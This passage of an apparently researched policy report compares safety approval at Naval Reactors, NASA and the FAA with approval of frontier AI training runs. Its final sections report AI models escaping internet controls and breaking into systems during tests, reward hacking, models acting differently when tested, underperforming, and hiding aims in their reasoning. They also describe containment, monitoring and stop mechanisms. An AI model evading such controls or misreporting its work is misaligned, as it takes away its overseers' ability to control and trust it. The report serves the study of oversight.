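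They read more than 1,700 of the roughly 12,000 incident reports from the nine land-based training reactors: every report since the start of 1988, every report about certain safety systems, and every report since 1983 that Naval Reactors had rated slightly more significant than the rest. This selection was more likely to find trouble than a random sample, although it relied partly on the program's own ratings. Typical reports concerned students who had cut off electrical power by mistake, which made the reactor shut itself down. None described an accident that had damaged the fuel.

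Over three years, the two field offices had carried out 919 formal audits, more than one every working day, and headquarters had carried out 28. GAO's auditors checked a selection of the problems these audits found, and all of those had been fixed. GAO presented its findings to a House panel in April 1991, in *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991). According to NASA, the auditors said they had "found no significant deficiencies". Their full report made no recommendations.

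The record includes some failures. For three months in 1986, Knolls had Navy personnel remove asbestos while the level in the air exceeded the federal limit. Naval Reactors' own investigators blamed "fundamental weaknesses" in how Knolls planned and controlled the work. This wasn't reactor work, but the laboratory and field office responsible for it were also responsible for reactor work. At Bettis, after 16 incidents in which workers might have inhaled or swallowed radioactive material, tests showed that none had. But Naval Reactors reviewed five of the incidents and raised the external doses recorded for the people involved.

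Outsiders also found problems that headquarters had not dealt with. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission pointed out that one training reactor would not meet certain limits on the release of radiation in an accident, and Naval Reactors then ordered changes. Between January 1988 and August 1990, Bettis reviewed 360 of the Commission's documents about problems in civilian plants and found that 30 applied to its own reactors. Naval Reactors was legally exempt from the Commission's authority, but it had asked for the Commission's review of the training reactor and chosen to read the documents.

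The auditors had full access and looked for signs that the program was using secrecy to hide embarrassments. They questioned the classification of 11 documents out of thousands, and Naval Reactors agreed that six of the 11 should not have been classified. None of the 11 contained damaging safety information, and one was about an employee who got a mild shock from a vending machine.

These findings cover the laboratories and training reactors the auditors visited, not the ships or shipyards. The nine training reactors had run for a total of 247 reactor-years, seldom at full power. NASA's 2003 review covered the whole program, but its team came to learn from the Navy's methods and restated the 1991 findings without repeating the audit.

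### The Thresher

The Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, sank during a test dive in the Atlantic on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Naval Reactors was responsible for the submarine's reactor plant, and other parts of the Bureau of Ships were responsible for nearly everything else. Duncan's account of the years before the loss therefore lets readers compare two ways of controlling the work on the same ship.

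The trouble was in the pipes that carried seawater to cool the machinery. These pipes had to withstand the full pressure of the ocean. Shipyards joined many of them by brazing, in which a melted silver alloy flows into the gap between two pieces of metal. Brazed joints could be sound, but at the time nobody could reliably check one without cutting it open. Welding, which melts the pipes themselves together, cost more but made a stronger joint that could be checked by X-ray.

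In November 1960 a brazed joint gave way on another submarine, the Barbel, near the greatest depth it was meant to reach. About 18 tons of water came in before the crew got the ship to the surface. The next year Rickover ordered welded joints for the seawater pipes in reactor compartments, and the shipyards soon replaced most of the brazed joints under his control on the Thresher. The rest of the Bureau kept looking for ways to make and test better brazed joints. In June 1962 the Navy set off explosives near the Thresher to test its resistance to shock, and 28 brazed joints failed. Only one was in the reactor compartment, where few brazed joints remained, and it was a pinhole leak in a pipe that didn't carry seawater.

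Rickover's own area had problems as well. In October 1961 his representative at the Portsmouth yard, Captain John Hinchey, had staff recheck X-rays of reactor plant welds that the yard's laboratory had accepted. Many of the X-rays fell short of the standard, and some were too poor to show whether the weld was sound. Rickover stopped all reactor work at the yard, sent in a team of engineers, and had them recommend that Hinchey's division make the final decision on such X-rays. When the yard found the same problem with X-rays of pipe welds outside the reactor plant on a sister ship, its commander argued that they were probably good enough to show any major defect.

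The Thresher came back to Portsmouth for an overhaul that summer. The Bureau told the yard to test as many brazed joints as possible with ultrasound, a new method. The yard tested 145 of the older joints, and 13.8 percent failed. Testing more would have meant stripping insulation from pipes in a ship that was already behind schedule. On 4 December the yard stopped testing the older joints and did not tell the Bureau.

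This contrast is the best evidence that Rickover's arrangement made a difference. When an inspector found bad welds in the reactor plant, the report reached someone who had the power to stop the work and used it. Elsewhere in the ship, the yard could stop looking for bad welds without its superiors knowing. But Duncan admired Rickover, so his account may have favored him, and the reactor X-rays had been poor for some time before anyone checked them.

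Rickover's authority also had limits. In 1961 he learned that the Thresher's first trials would include a routine dive straight to test depth, the greatest depth at which it was meant to operate. He forced the yard to take it down a hundred feet at a time. In 1963, the captain reported no outstanding problems with the reactor plant, so nobody from Naval Reactors sailed with the ship. In a drill before it left, the crew had taken 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak.

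The Navy's court of inquiry could not examine the wreck in a dry dock, so it worked from testimony, photographs and records. According to CBS News, the Navy believes a pipe burst inside the ship and caused electrical trouble, which shut down the reactor. The Thresher then had no power to drive itself upward. The Independent reported, from documents the Navy released after a lawsuit, that the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks was an old design that nobody had tested at such depths, and that it proved inadequate. The documents also show that crews lacked training for a reactor shutdown at depth.

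Others dispute the order of events. An analysis of underwater sound recordings in USS Virginia Base's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER* puts an electrical failure first, at 9:11 that morning. On this account, the failure stopped the pumps that circulated water through the reactor, and the reactor shut down at once, so a burst pipe isn't needed to explain the shutdown. A research team writing for the U.S. Naval Institute has since studied the released records and puts more weight on the decision to nearly double the test depth, from 700 feet to 1,300. The team also found that a chart of the ship's last 20 minutes of sound is missing from the record. Without it, the question will be hard to settle.

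Either way, the reactor had shut down when the crew most needed it. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute explains that at high speed the reactor's pumps needed power from the ship's turbine generators, so if the generators stopped, the pumps and the reactor stopped too. At low speed the pumps could have run on the battery and kept the reactor going. Nobody told the submarine force that low speed was safer for deep dives until after the loss, when the court recommended it. Headquarters controlled the reactor's operating procedures, so this was presumably its failure, and inspection at Portsmouth would not have caught it.

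The reactor's automatic shutdown protected the core, as its designers intended. USNI News' *Newly Declassified Report Shows How Rickover Worked to Explain Radiation Risk* (2022) recounts how Rickover assured Congress and the public that the wreck posed no danger of a nuclear explosion or a major radiation leak. The program does not count the Thresher as a reactor accident, which is fair by its own definition, but that definition does not cover the possibility that protecting the reactor helped to sink the ship.

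After the loss the Navy also set up SUBSAFE, a program that certifies the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and let it surface. In that program one office sets the technical requirements and another checks that builders meet them, while Naval Reactors still does both for the reactor.

### What a clean record can prove

By 2003 the program had accumulated 5,400 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If the chance of an accident in any one reactor-year is *r*, the chance of none in 5,400 is about *e* to the power of −5,400*r*. That falls to 5 percent when *r* is 3 divided by 5,400, or 1 in 1,800. So we can be 95 percent confident that the true risk was no higher than 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year.

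With the 103 reactors the program had in 2003, a yearly risk of 1 in 1,800 per reactor would mean an accident about every 17 years. The true risk may be far lower, but we can't tell that from the absence of accidents alone.

The program has kept about 100 reactors since 2003, which would add some 2,300 reactor-years, for a total of roughly 7,700. If there has been no accident since, the upper limit on the accident rate falls to about 1 in 2,600 per reactor-year, or one accident every 27 years in today's fleet of 96 reactors. The 247 reactor-years that GAO looked at would give a much higher limit of 1 in 82.

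The calculation also treats every reactor-year as a separate trial with the same risk. Ships of one class share a design, so a hidden flaw could affect all of them at once, and a young reactor may behave differently from an old one.

To credit the approval process, we would also need to know what would have happened without it. Suppose the same program without approval letters would have had a 1 in 7,700 risk of an accident per reactor-year. It would still have had a 37 percent chance of getting through 7,700 reactor-years without one, so we can't tell from the record whether approval made the program safer.

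### Other reasons for the record

Several other things could explain a clean record. One customer buys slowly changing designs, with large safety margins, from suppliers who know the work. Naval reactors are also much smaller than civilian ones. The seven training reactors running in 1991 had less combined power than one typical commercial plant, so there was less heat to remove if something went wrong.

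The crews may matter as much. Operators train for more than a year to qualify and must requalify every two years. GAO found that a civilian contractor needed at least five years of training, starting with a technical degree, to supervise a shift at one of the Navy's training reactors. The civilian regulator required a high school diploma and four years of experience and training. Naval crews also have fewer alarms to misread, because designers allow only those that require a response. At Three Mile Island, more than 50 alarms were already active before the 1979 accident, and 100 more came on when it started.

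Secrecy could also explain the record, because outsiders might not know about every accident. It could hide a minor accident on a ship, but it is less likely to have hidden a serious one from everyone for 70 years. GAO found no sign of a cover-up where it looked.

The Soviet naval reactor program is a rough comparison, since it also had a single customer, military crews and a great deal of secrecy. In July 1961 the Soviet submarine K-19 lost coolant from a reactor at sea. According to Defense Media Network, the crew rigged an emergency cooling system in time to prevent a meltdown, but 14 of them eventually died from the radiation. Secrecy and a single customer were therefore not enough to make a naval reactor safe, but the Soviet and American programs differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

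The effect of approval is also hard to separate from the other explanations, because headquarters used approval to protect the margins, limit changes and set the training. If nobody could refuse, a shipyard that was running late might have weakened all three, as Portsmouth weakened its testing of brazed joints. So approval probably helped, although the accident record alone can't show how much. The Portsmouth case also suggests that approval needs an inspector who can stop work and go directly to someone who will back him up.

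The system's drawbacks are easier to identify than to measure. Every recommendation waits for a written answer, and a bad set of X-rays could stop all the reactor work in a shipyard. The Navy paid for welded joints where brazed ones were cheaper, for heavy shielding, for years of training, and for hundreds of audits a year that mostly found minor problems. Because designers have to justify any departure from an existing plant, a better idea can lose to a familiar one. Keeping untried parts out of the reactors also gave the program fewer chances to find out whether they would have worked.

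## What happened when other agencies took back or gave away technical approval?

Naval Reactors kept its approval system after Rickover left, but adopting such a system from scratch is harder for another agency. NASA tried after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, had done the opposite and let manufacturers' employees approve much of the design on its behalf.

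### The shuttle before 2003

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck a wing. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, so managers treated it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The board thought the managers should have had to prove that the shuttle was safe.

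The program manager signed the waivers for requirements the shuttle did not meet, and also controlled the schedule and the budget. The board counted 3,233 waivers for components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had left more than a third of them unreviewed for ten years. The program also paid for most of the safety staff whose job was to check it, which congressional auditors had criticized in 1990. In 1996, NASA had contracted much of the safety work to a single company, and it had lost many of the experienced engineers who could have judged that work.

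The board cited two better examples, Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, the submarine program set up after the loss of the Thresher. It recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to be responsible for the shuttle's requirements. Only this authority could grant waivers, and it would verify separately that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

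### Two naval models

NASA and the Navy began comparing their safety practices in August 2002, six months before the accident. NASA (2002) noted that both ran complex systems in dangerous places but differed in how much they relied on earlier designs and in their chances of recovering from a failure. The second volume, in July 2003, added that a failure on the shuttle could turn into a disaster much faster than one in a naval reactor.

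The team also compared how each program settled technical disputes. On the shuttle, the program manager chaired a board where the directors of engineering, safety and flight operations could give advice. If he rejected their advice, they could appeal to the head of their NASA center, but they had no veto. At Naval Reactors, such disputes go to the director.

The accident board wrote that both naval programs separated technical authority from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. This is true of SUBSAFE, where a submarine project manager needs the agreement of the Navy's chief engineer. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that his engineering office was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. It is only partly true of Naval Reactors, whose director is responsible for cost and schedule as well as engineering. NASA found that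 Naval Reactors was organized more like the shuttle program than like SUBSAFE. It differed from the shuttle program mainly in having stronger engineering sections, whose agreement a project officer needed, though even its safety section has no veto.

So NASA was really copying SUBSAFE when it set up a separate authority. The comparison team saw a drawback in this, because each additional person with a veto reduces the project manager's authority and makes the manager harder to hold accountable. Responsibility moves up to the first person above everyone with a veto. At Naval Reactors that is the director, who works only on naval reactors. At NASA it could be the administrator, who is also responsible for telescopes, planetary probes and aircraft research.

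### The warrant holders

NASA took almost two years to set up the new authority. In January 2004 the Return to Flight Task Group (2004), a panel of outsiders that checked NASA's response to the accident, reported that the authority was still at the planning stage. Some safety staff thought they were losing power to the engineers. The NASA centers, large field sites with their own directors, argued that they could manage technical authority better than headquarters could.

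NASA issued the policy in November 2004 and gave the authority to its chief engineer, Rex Geveden. Earlier chief engineers had mostly given advice, but Geveden could refuse to sign the certificate that a shuttle needed before launch, and only he could waive a technical requirement. He delegated this power to experts called warrant holders, each responsible for a system such as the shuttle's propulsion or a subject such as thermal analysis. NASA had 44 of them by the spring of 2005, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005). They did not need his consent for each decision, and the programs did not control the budget that paid them.

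The board recommended that all the shuttle's safety staff report to headquarters, but NASA kept them under the center directors because it wanted those directors to remain responsible for safety. NASA did reduce shuttle managers' control over the program's safety spending. They had approved about 99 percent of it before the accident and approved about 70 percent afterwards, according to the Return to Flight Task Group (2005).

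In April 2005 Geveden and his experts still had about 300 waivers to review before the shuttle Discovery could fly. Columbia had had about 6,000. The drop overstates the improvement, because some of the people responsible for meeting requirements had found a way around waivers. Seven members of the task group describe an example in observations they added to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). The team working on the fuel tank planned to list its unfinished certification work in a "Verification Limitations Document", which it said would remove the need for any waivers.

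At a review in February 2005, a senior manager remarked that items didn't have to be certified to fly. Nobody objected, although someone more senior was at the table. The seven also thought the launch date was driving the engineering. NASA moved the date 14 times, usually to one only a few months away, and engineers often said they would have chosen a different fix if they had known how much time they would have. For example, they left a heater off a fuel line, then had to bring the shuttle back from the launch pad to install one.

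One of the seven was William Wegner, Rickover's former deputy, which may help explain why they judged NASA by naval standards. They wrote with hindsight and also praised real improvements to the shuttle. But their examples show that a new right to refuse waivers could do little about people who avoided asking for one. As the accident board had wanted, the technical authority was not responsible for the launch date.

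Discovery flew in July 2005. Another large piece of foam came off the tank, but it missed the shuttle.

### How much of it lasted

In October 2003 the accident board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told a congressional hearing that he wanted a process that would still work once cost and schedule pressure returned. SpaceNews reported that he did not want to depend on senior managers stepping in at the last minute.

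The warrant system did not last that long. Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in 2005, and Geveden moved to another headquarters post within a year of his appointment. In 2006 NASA began to replace the warrant holders with its existing engineering organizations and a chief engineer for each project, with authority running through the center directors. This had some advantages, since the engineers who knew the system would also own its requirements and it would be clearer who was in charge. But it gave authority back to the centers, which had opposed the original plan and presumably needed work from the programs to keep their staff busy.

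Griffin explained the new arrangement in an e-mail that April. The technical authority would certify that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the program manager would certify that the program had met them, and the safety staff would certify that the manager was right. The program manager could not change the safety requirements, but the engineers had no say over the mission's goals.

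NASA kept the independent funding and the process for escalating disagreements. According to its *Technical Authority FAQs*, a dispute between the engineers and a program went up one level at a time, as far as the administrator if necessary.

In 2017 NASA began reviewing whether its system of technical authority still met the accident board's intent. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), a memo recording the outcome, lists a proposal to narrow the scope of technical authority, which the reviewers dropped after hearing from others in the agency. The deciding council kept the structure and the independent funding. Because roles were still unclear fifteen years after Columbia, it also ordered that they be clarified, along with a check for gaps in the funding and a quicker path for dissent where appropriate. The memo records decisions without evidence, so it doesn't show how often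 an engineer had stopped something.

The shuttle's later record can't settle the question either. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, the second of them Columbia, then flew 22 more through 2011 without losing another crew. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 68 percent.

NASA copied the parts of the naval system that could be written into policy. It named individuals who owned requirements, took the power to grant waivers away from program managers, funded the reviewers separately, and gave dissenters a way to take their objections to the agency's leaders. It didn't copy the director's eight-year term or the careers that engineers spend inside one small office. NASA also had many kinds of product, while Naval Reactors has one. Naval Reactors had set requirements that contractors could meet, but NASA's new technical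 authority inherited a shuttle that already fell short of thousands of NASA's requirements. Strict enforcement would have grounded the shuttle, so the authority had to start by deciding which shortfalls to accept.

### How the FAA delegates

Before an airline can use a new type of aircraft, the FAA must certify that the design meets its safety rules. The manufacturer first agrees with the agency on which rules apply. It then writes certification plans, which explain the tests and calculations it will use to show that each part of the design complies. The FAA decides which findings of compliance to make itself and which to delegate. For a delegated finding, an authorized employee of the manufacturer reviews the evidence and signs on the government's behalf. The FAA issues the final certificate.

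Manufacturers' employees have done some of the FAA's certification work for more than half a century. For a long time the FAA appointed them individually and dealt with them directly. In 2009 Boeing moved to a newer arrangement, in which the FAA authorizes the company and the company chooses and manages the employees who sign for the FAA. By the late 2010s Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, and the FAA office overseeing the company had about 45 staff.

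There are good arguments for delegation. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The engineers who design a flight control system also know it better than a government reviewer seeing it for the first time. The FAA would struggle to hire specialists in everything, and manufacturers would have to wait for answers while it looked for them. The safety record was also good, with no passenger deaths in US airline accidents between February 2009 and April 2018. That record, like the naval one, doesn't show which part of the system produced it.

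### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees. The system then relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle at which the wing met the air.

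That sensor gave false readings on a new Lion Air aircraft in October 2018 and on a new Ethiopian Airlines aircraft in March 2019. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose of each plane down, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA at first delegated about a third of the certification plans for the MAX, but by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the more powerful version of MCAS, but that key certification engineers did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the change. In October 2019, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reported that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's work on it.

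The House transportation committee's investigation, which ended in September 2020, gave more attention to the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the authorized employees knew about the test, and none told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorized employees who answered reported possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

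The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists. In one dispute, FAA engineers wanted Boeing to better protect the MAX's rudder cables from fragments of a broken engine. The FAA had kept that decision for itself, so taking approval back from Boeing would not have helped its engineers.

In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary considered the FAA's delegation system sound overall and recommended improving it. That view fits the other findings if the main failure was that the FAA delegated something without understanding how dangerous it was. But the pressure on Boeing's employees suggests that some of them would have had trouble doing the delegated work even if the FAA had been better informed.

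### What changed at the FAA

Congress had been pushing the FAA to delegate more, most recently in a law signed three weeks before the Lion Air crash, but in December 2020 it passed a law that restricted delegation. The new law required the FAA to approve the people a company chose to do delegated work, and set penalties for managers who interfered with them. The FAA could no longer delegate findings about a critical system until it had checked the assumptions about how pilots would respond. Manufacturers also had to disclose more about such systems.

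The FAA kept the approval of the redesigned MCAS for itself. It also took over the final inspection of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022, which comes before it issues the certificate that allows the aircraft to fly.

Even so, experts convened at Congress's request reported in February 2024 that Boeing managers still had opportunities to retaliate against the authorized employees, for example when setting salaries or choosing whom to lay off first. The month before, a panel had blown out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it, which was a manufacturing error rather than a failure of design approval. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years, and that September it let the company resume issuing some of the final certificates, in alternate weeks with the FAA.

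### What an approving office seems to need

The conditions below are inferred from two cases, both well known because people died. Nobody holds an inquiry into an agency whose delegation works, so these cases may make both delegation and imitation look worse than they are.

The approving office should employ the people who give technical approval, and should set their pay and promotions. NASA changed who paid many of its reviewers. Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA depended on Boeing for their careers, and their legal duty to the FAA did not fully protect them.

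The office needs enough engineers of its own to recognize a dangerous proposal, and it has to hear about every significant change. FAA engineers could not question one version of MCAS because they didn't know it existed. At Naval Reactors, a changed proposal goes back to the people who agreed to the original. That rule addresses the problem that the inspector general described, though it would not have caught every problem with MCAS.

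An office can probably delegate routine work safely if it decides for itself what counts as routine. Naval Reactors, for example, lets its contractors approve a foundry's casting process. The FAA would need more people to keep only the decisions on new or critical systems, but not 10,000 more, and it would have to identify those systems early.

The requirements should be ones a good contractor can meet. Otherwise the office spends its time on exceptions, and people learn not to ask for them.

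The power to refuse approval also needs protection from changes in leadership. NASA created its warrant system by internal policy and replaced it the same way. Naval Reactors is backed by a statute, and its director serves an eight-year term. Legal authority is not enough by itself. The FAA had plenty, but its managers still overruled their engineers, who needed a way to make someone above those managers respond to their objections.

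The two cases don't settle whether the approving office should also control the budget and the schedule. The director of Naval Reactors controls both, and can delay a reactor without asking anyone whose deadline will suffer. SUBSAFE and NASA's technical authority separate approval from budget and schedule, so that the person judging safety has less reason to hurry. The FAA doesn't build aircraft, but some of its managers still gave way to a manufacturer that was in a hurry.

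## What could an outside office approve in a frontier AI training run?

An office can only approve work that stops and waits for an answer, as a naval contractor's work does. A company training a frontier AI model also works in stages, and the points where it could wait are fairly easy to identify. But at each point the reviewer would have much weaker evidence than a reactor engineer has.

### The stages of a run

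A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. A training run is the computation that sets the weights. Before it starts, the company chooses the data, the amount of computing power and the training method, usually after trying several methods on small models.

An outside reviewer could read this plan, the results of the small runs and the list of points at which the company intends to stop and test. The reviewer could refuse the size of the run, a source of data or a method. A refusal at this stage comes before there is a model to pose any risk, but the reviewer also has the least evidence to judge by. Admiral Donald was in a similar position in 2005, when he approved a concept for a spacecraft reactor that nobody had built, though he had physics calculations and decades of experience with other reactors.

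President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the US government before training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to explain how they would reduce the hazards. The order did not require government approval. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that it also did not require any particular test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

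The next stage is pretraining, in which the training program feeds the model an enormous amount of text, has it predict each next word or part of a word, and adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely. A reviewer would see a curve of average error falling over weeks, and periodic checkpoints.

The reviewer could stop the run, or could require the company beforehand to leave out certain data, such as detailed material on making dangerous viruses. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists this kind of filtering among five current safeguards. The request has to come early because once the model has learned the material, the company has to try to remove it with a separate technique called unlearning. During most of pretraining the model can only predict text, so the reviewer can still stop the run before most of the risk arises. The main exception is theft,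 since a stolen checkpoint works just as well for the thief.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program called a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Some tasks are mathematics problems. Others are software projects in which the model writes and runs code on real computers, a great many times and mostly with nobody watching. The model may also learn to cheat by finding a way to score well without doing what the task was for. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls this reward hacking and lists it among the risks that grow as models become more capable.

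A reviewer could examine the tasks, the graders, the barriers around the computers and a sample of what the model did. The reviewer could then refuse a set of tasks, access to a tool, or permission to continue past the next checkpoint. A refusal is more likely to come in time if the office approves the run one increment at a time, because the company has to stop and ask again before the model gets much stronger. If the office approves a whole stage at once, the model could become dangerous halfway through a run that is already approved.

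Companies have used increments like these to decide when to repeat tests. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI's rule would require six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

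Testing a checkpoint can be dangerous. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company did not plan to release. An office that reviewed only releases would not have reviewed that model.

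A reviewer would therefore have to approve the test as well as read the results, much as Naval Reactors approves the procedure for testing a new ship. The reviewer could refuse a test that was too dangerous, or refuse more training because of the scores. The model would already have the ability by the time it was scored, though only in a file that the company controls.

Employees then start to use the model in their own work. At OpenAI it can now reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. A reviewer could refuse a particular permission, such as the right to change the code that trains the next model. The review would come before the risk only if the office treated internal use as a separate step from release. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice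 for frontier AI development* (2026), warned in October that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

Release is the last stage, when the reviewer can see the most evidence, including tests by outsiders and any alarming behavior during internal use. The office could refuse release or allow it only to certain customers. That would protect the public, but only after the company had already taken the risks of training and internal use. A company can also delay release itself. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Such a pause doesn't by itself stop a company from using a model or training its successor. If a company publishes its weights, release is also the last chance for anyone to refuse, because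 other people will then have copies.

### How good is the evidence?

Naval Reactors can require a valve to meet a written limit. An engineer calculates the stress in the metal, a laboratory tests it, and the specification sets a maximum stress. There are still surprises, such as the radioactive corrosion that built up at Shippingport, but a valve that holds at a certain temperature and pressure in the laboratory will probably hold at the same temperature and pressure in a ship.

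AI developers can forecast the average pretraining error of a large run quite well from a few small runs, because the error tends to fall along a smooth curve as computing power grows. In a simple version of this curve, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks by the same fraction with every doubling of computing power. If the fraction is 7 percent, ten doublings leave 0.93^10, or about 48 percent, of that part.

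A reviewer cares more about whether the model can break into a power company's computers, and the average error is a poor guide to that. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the model gets each one right with probability *q*, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of success is *q*^100, which is about 5 percent when *q* is 0.97 and about 37 percent when *q* is 0.99. A forecast that was off by two percentage points on each step would therefore be off by a factor of nearly eight on the whole task. The example exaggerates, because real tasks usually allow some recovery from mistakes, but it shows how steady improvement can make an ability seem to appear suddenly.

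Hastings-Woodhouse gives other reasons for caution. New abilities have surprised the models' developers, and nobody understands the relationship between training compute and performance very well. Future gains may also come in jumps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that both abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize when they are being tested more often than the company believes.

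Inclinations are the harder of the two to forecast. How often a model will get around a restriction depends on what its training rewarded, and there is no established curve for extrapolating from small runs. Models can also behave differently when tested, or do worse work without saying so. Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that it doesn't always reflect the model's real aims. OpenAI said it had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

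OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompting might draw out more. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one, which may only reflect poor tools or prompting. OpenAI also holds that some tests can help rule out a dangerous level of ability, which is hard to reconcile with the lower-bound view unless the model falls well short of that level. The company says it uses safety margins and has treated models as having reached the dangerous level when it couldn't rule that out.

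A safety case is meant to bring this sort of evidence together in one argument. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal to build towards, and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

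Anthropic's August report shows what such an argument looks like today. One of its main sections covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The section rests on eight claims, with evidence for each and odds stated in words. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. One of the supporting arguments, based on experiments with deliberately bad training, supports only "somewhat unlikely". If such misalignment exists anyway, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review is a poor substitute for one by a second laboratory.

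Section heads at Naval Reactors would not approve a valve that was only somewhat likely to hold. An AI office that required the same standard of proof would have to refuse nearly everything, at least at first. But the naval program took decades to build its library of requirements, and Rickover committed to pressurized water in 1949, when most experts thought it was too soon to choose.

AI reviewers would also have some advantages over reactor engineers. A company can copy a checkpoint and run thousands of tests on it at once, and if training goes wrong, it can return to an earlier copy. It can also try a method on a small scale first, as the Navy did with its land-based reactors. OpenAI did this in August, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and did smaller-scale training to learn how the model behaved. But a small model may lack the ability that makes the large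 one dangerous.

### What the companies approve now

The big developers already have their own approval systems. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies with published safety policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California's frontier AI law relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the state still has to settle how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. For now, each company writes its own requirements, decides whether it has met them, and gives the approval.

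OpenAI has published the most about how this works during training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release, and describes safety cases and reviews. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI said it had held back several models that needed more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

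In the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on containment because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without live internet access, behind three layers of barriers, and has teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out. Monitors cover all activity by frontier research models. OpenAI said it is stricter at this stage than after release because the models haven't finished their safety training, nobody reviews most of their actions individually, and researchers sometimes use very large setups, such as 10,000 agents working together on a famous mathematics problem.

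A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop. Control Room operates at the level of the computing infrastructure, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function into a program.

The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. On 20 September, a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person started checking three minutes later, and the work stopped after two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had told its staff to pause any activity if they couldn't dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert had that priority, staff missed the deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

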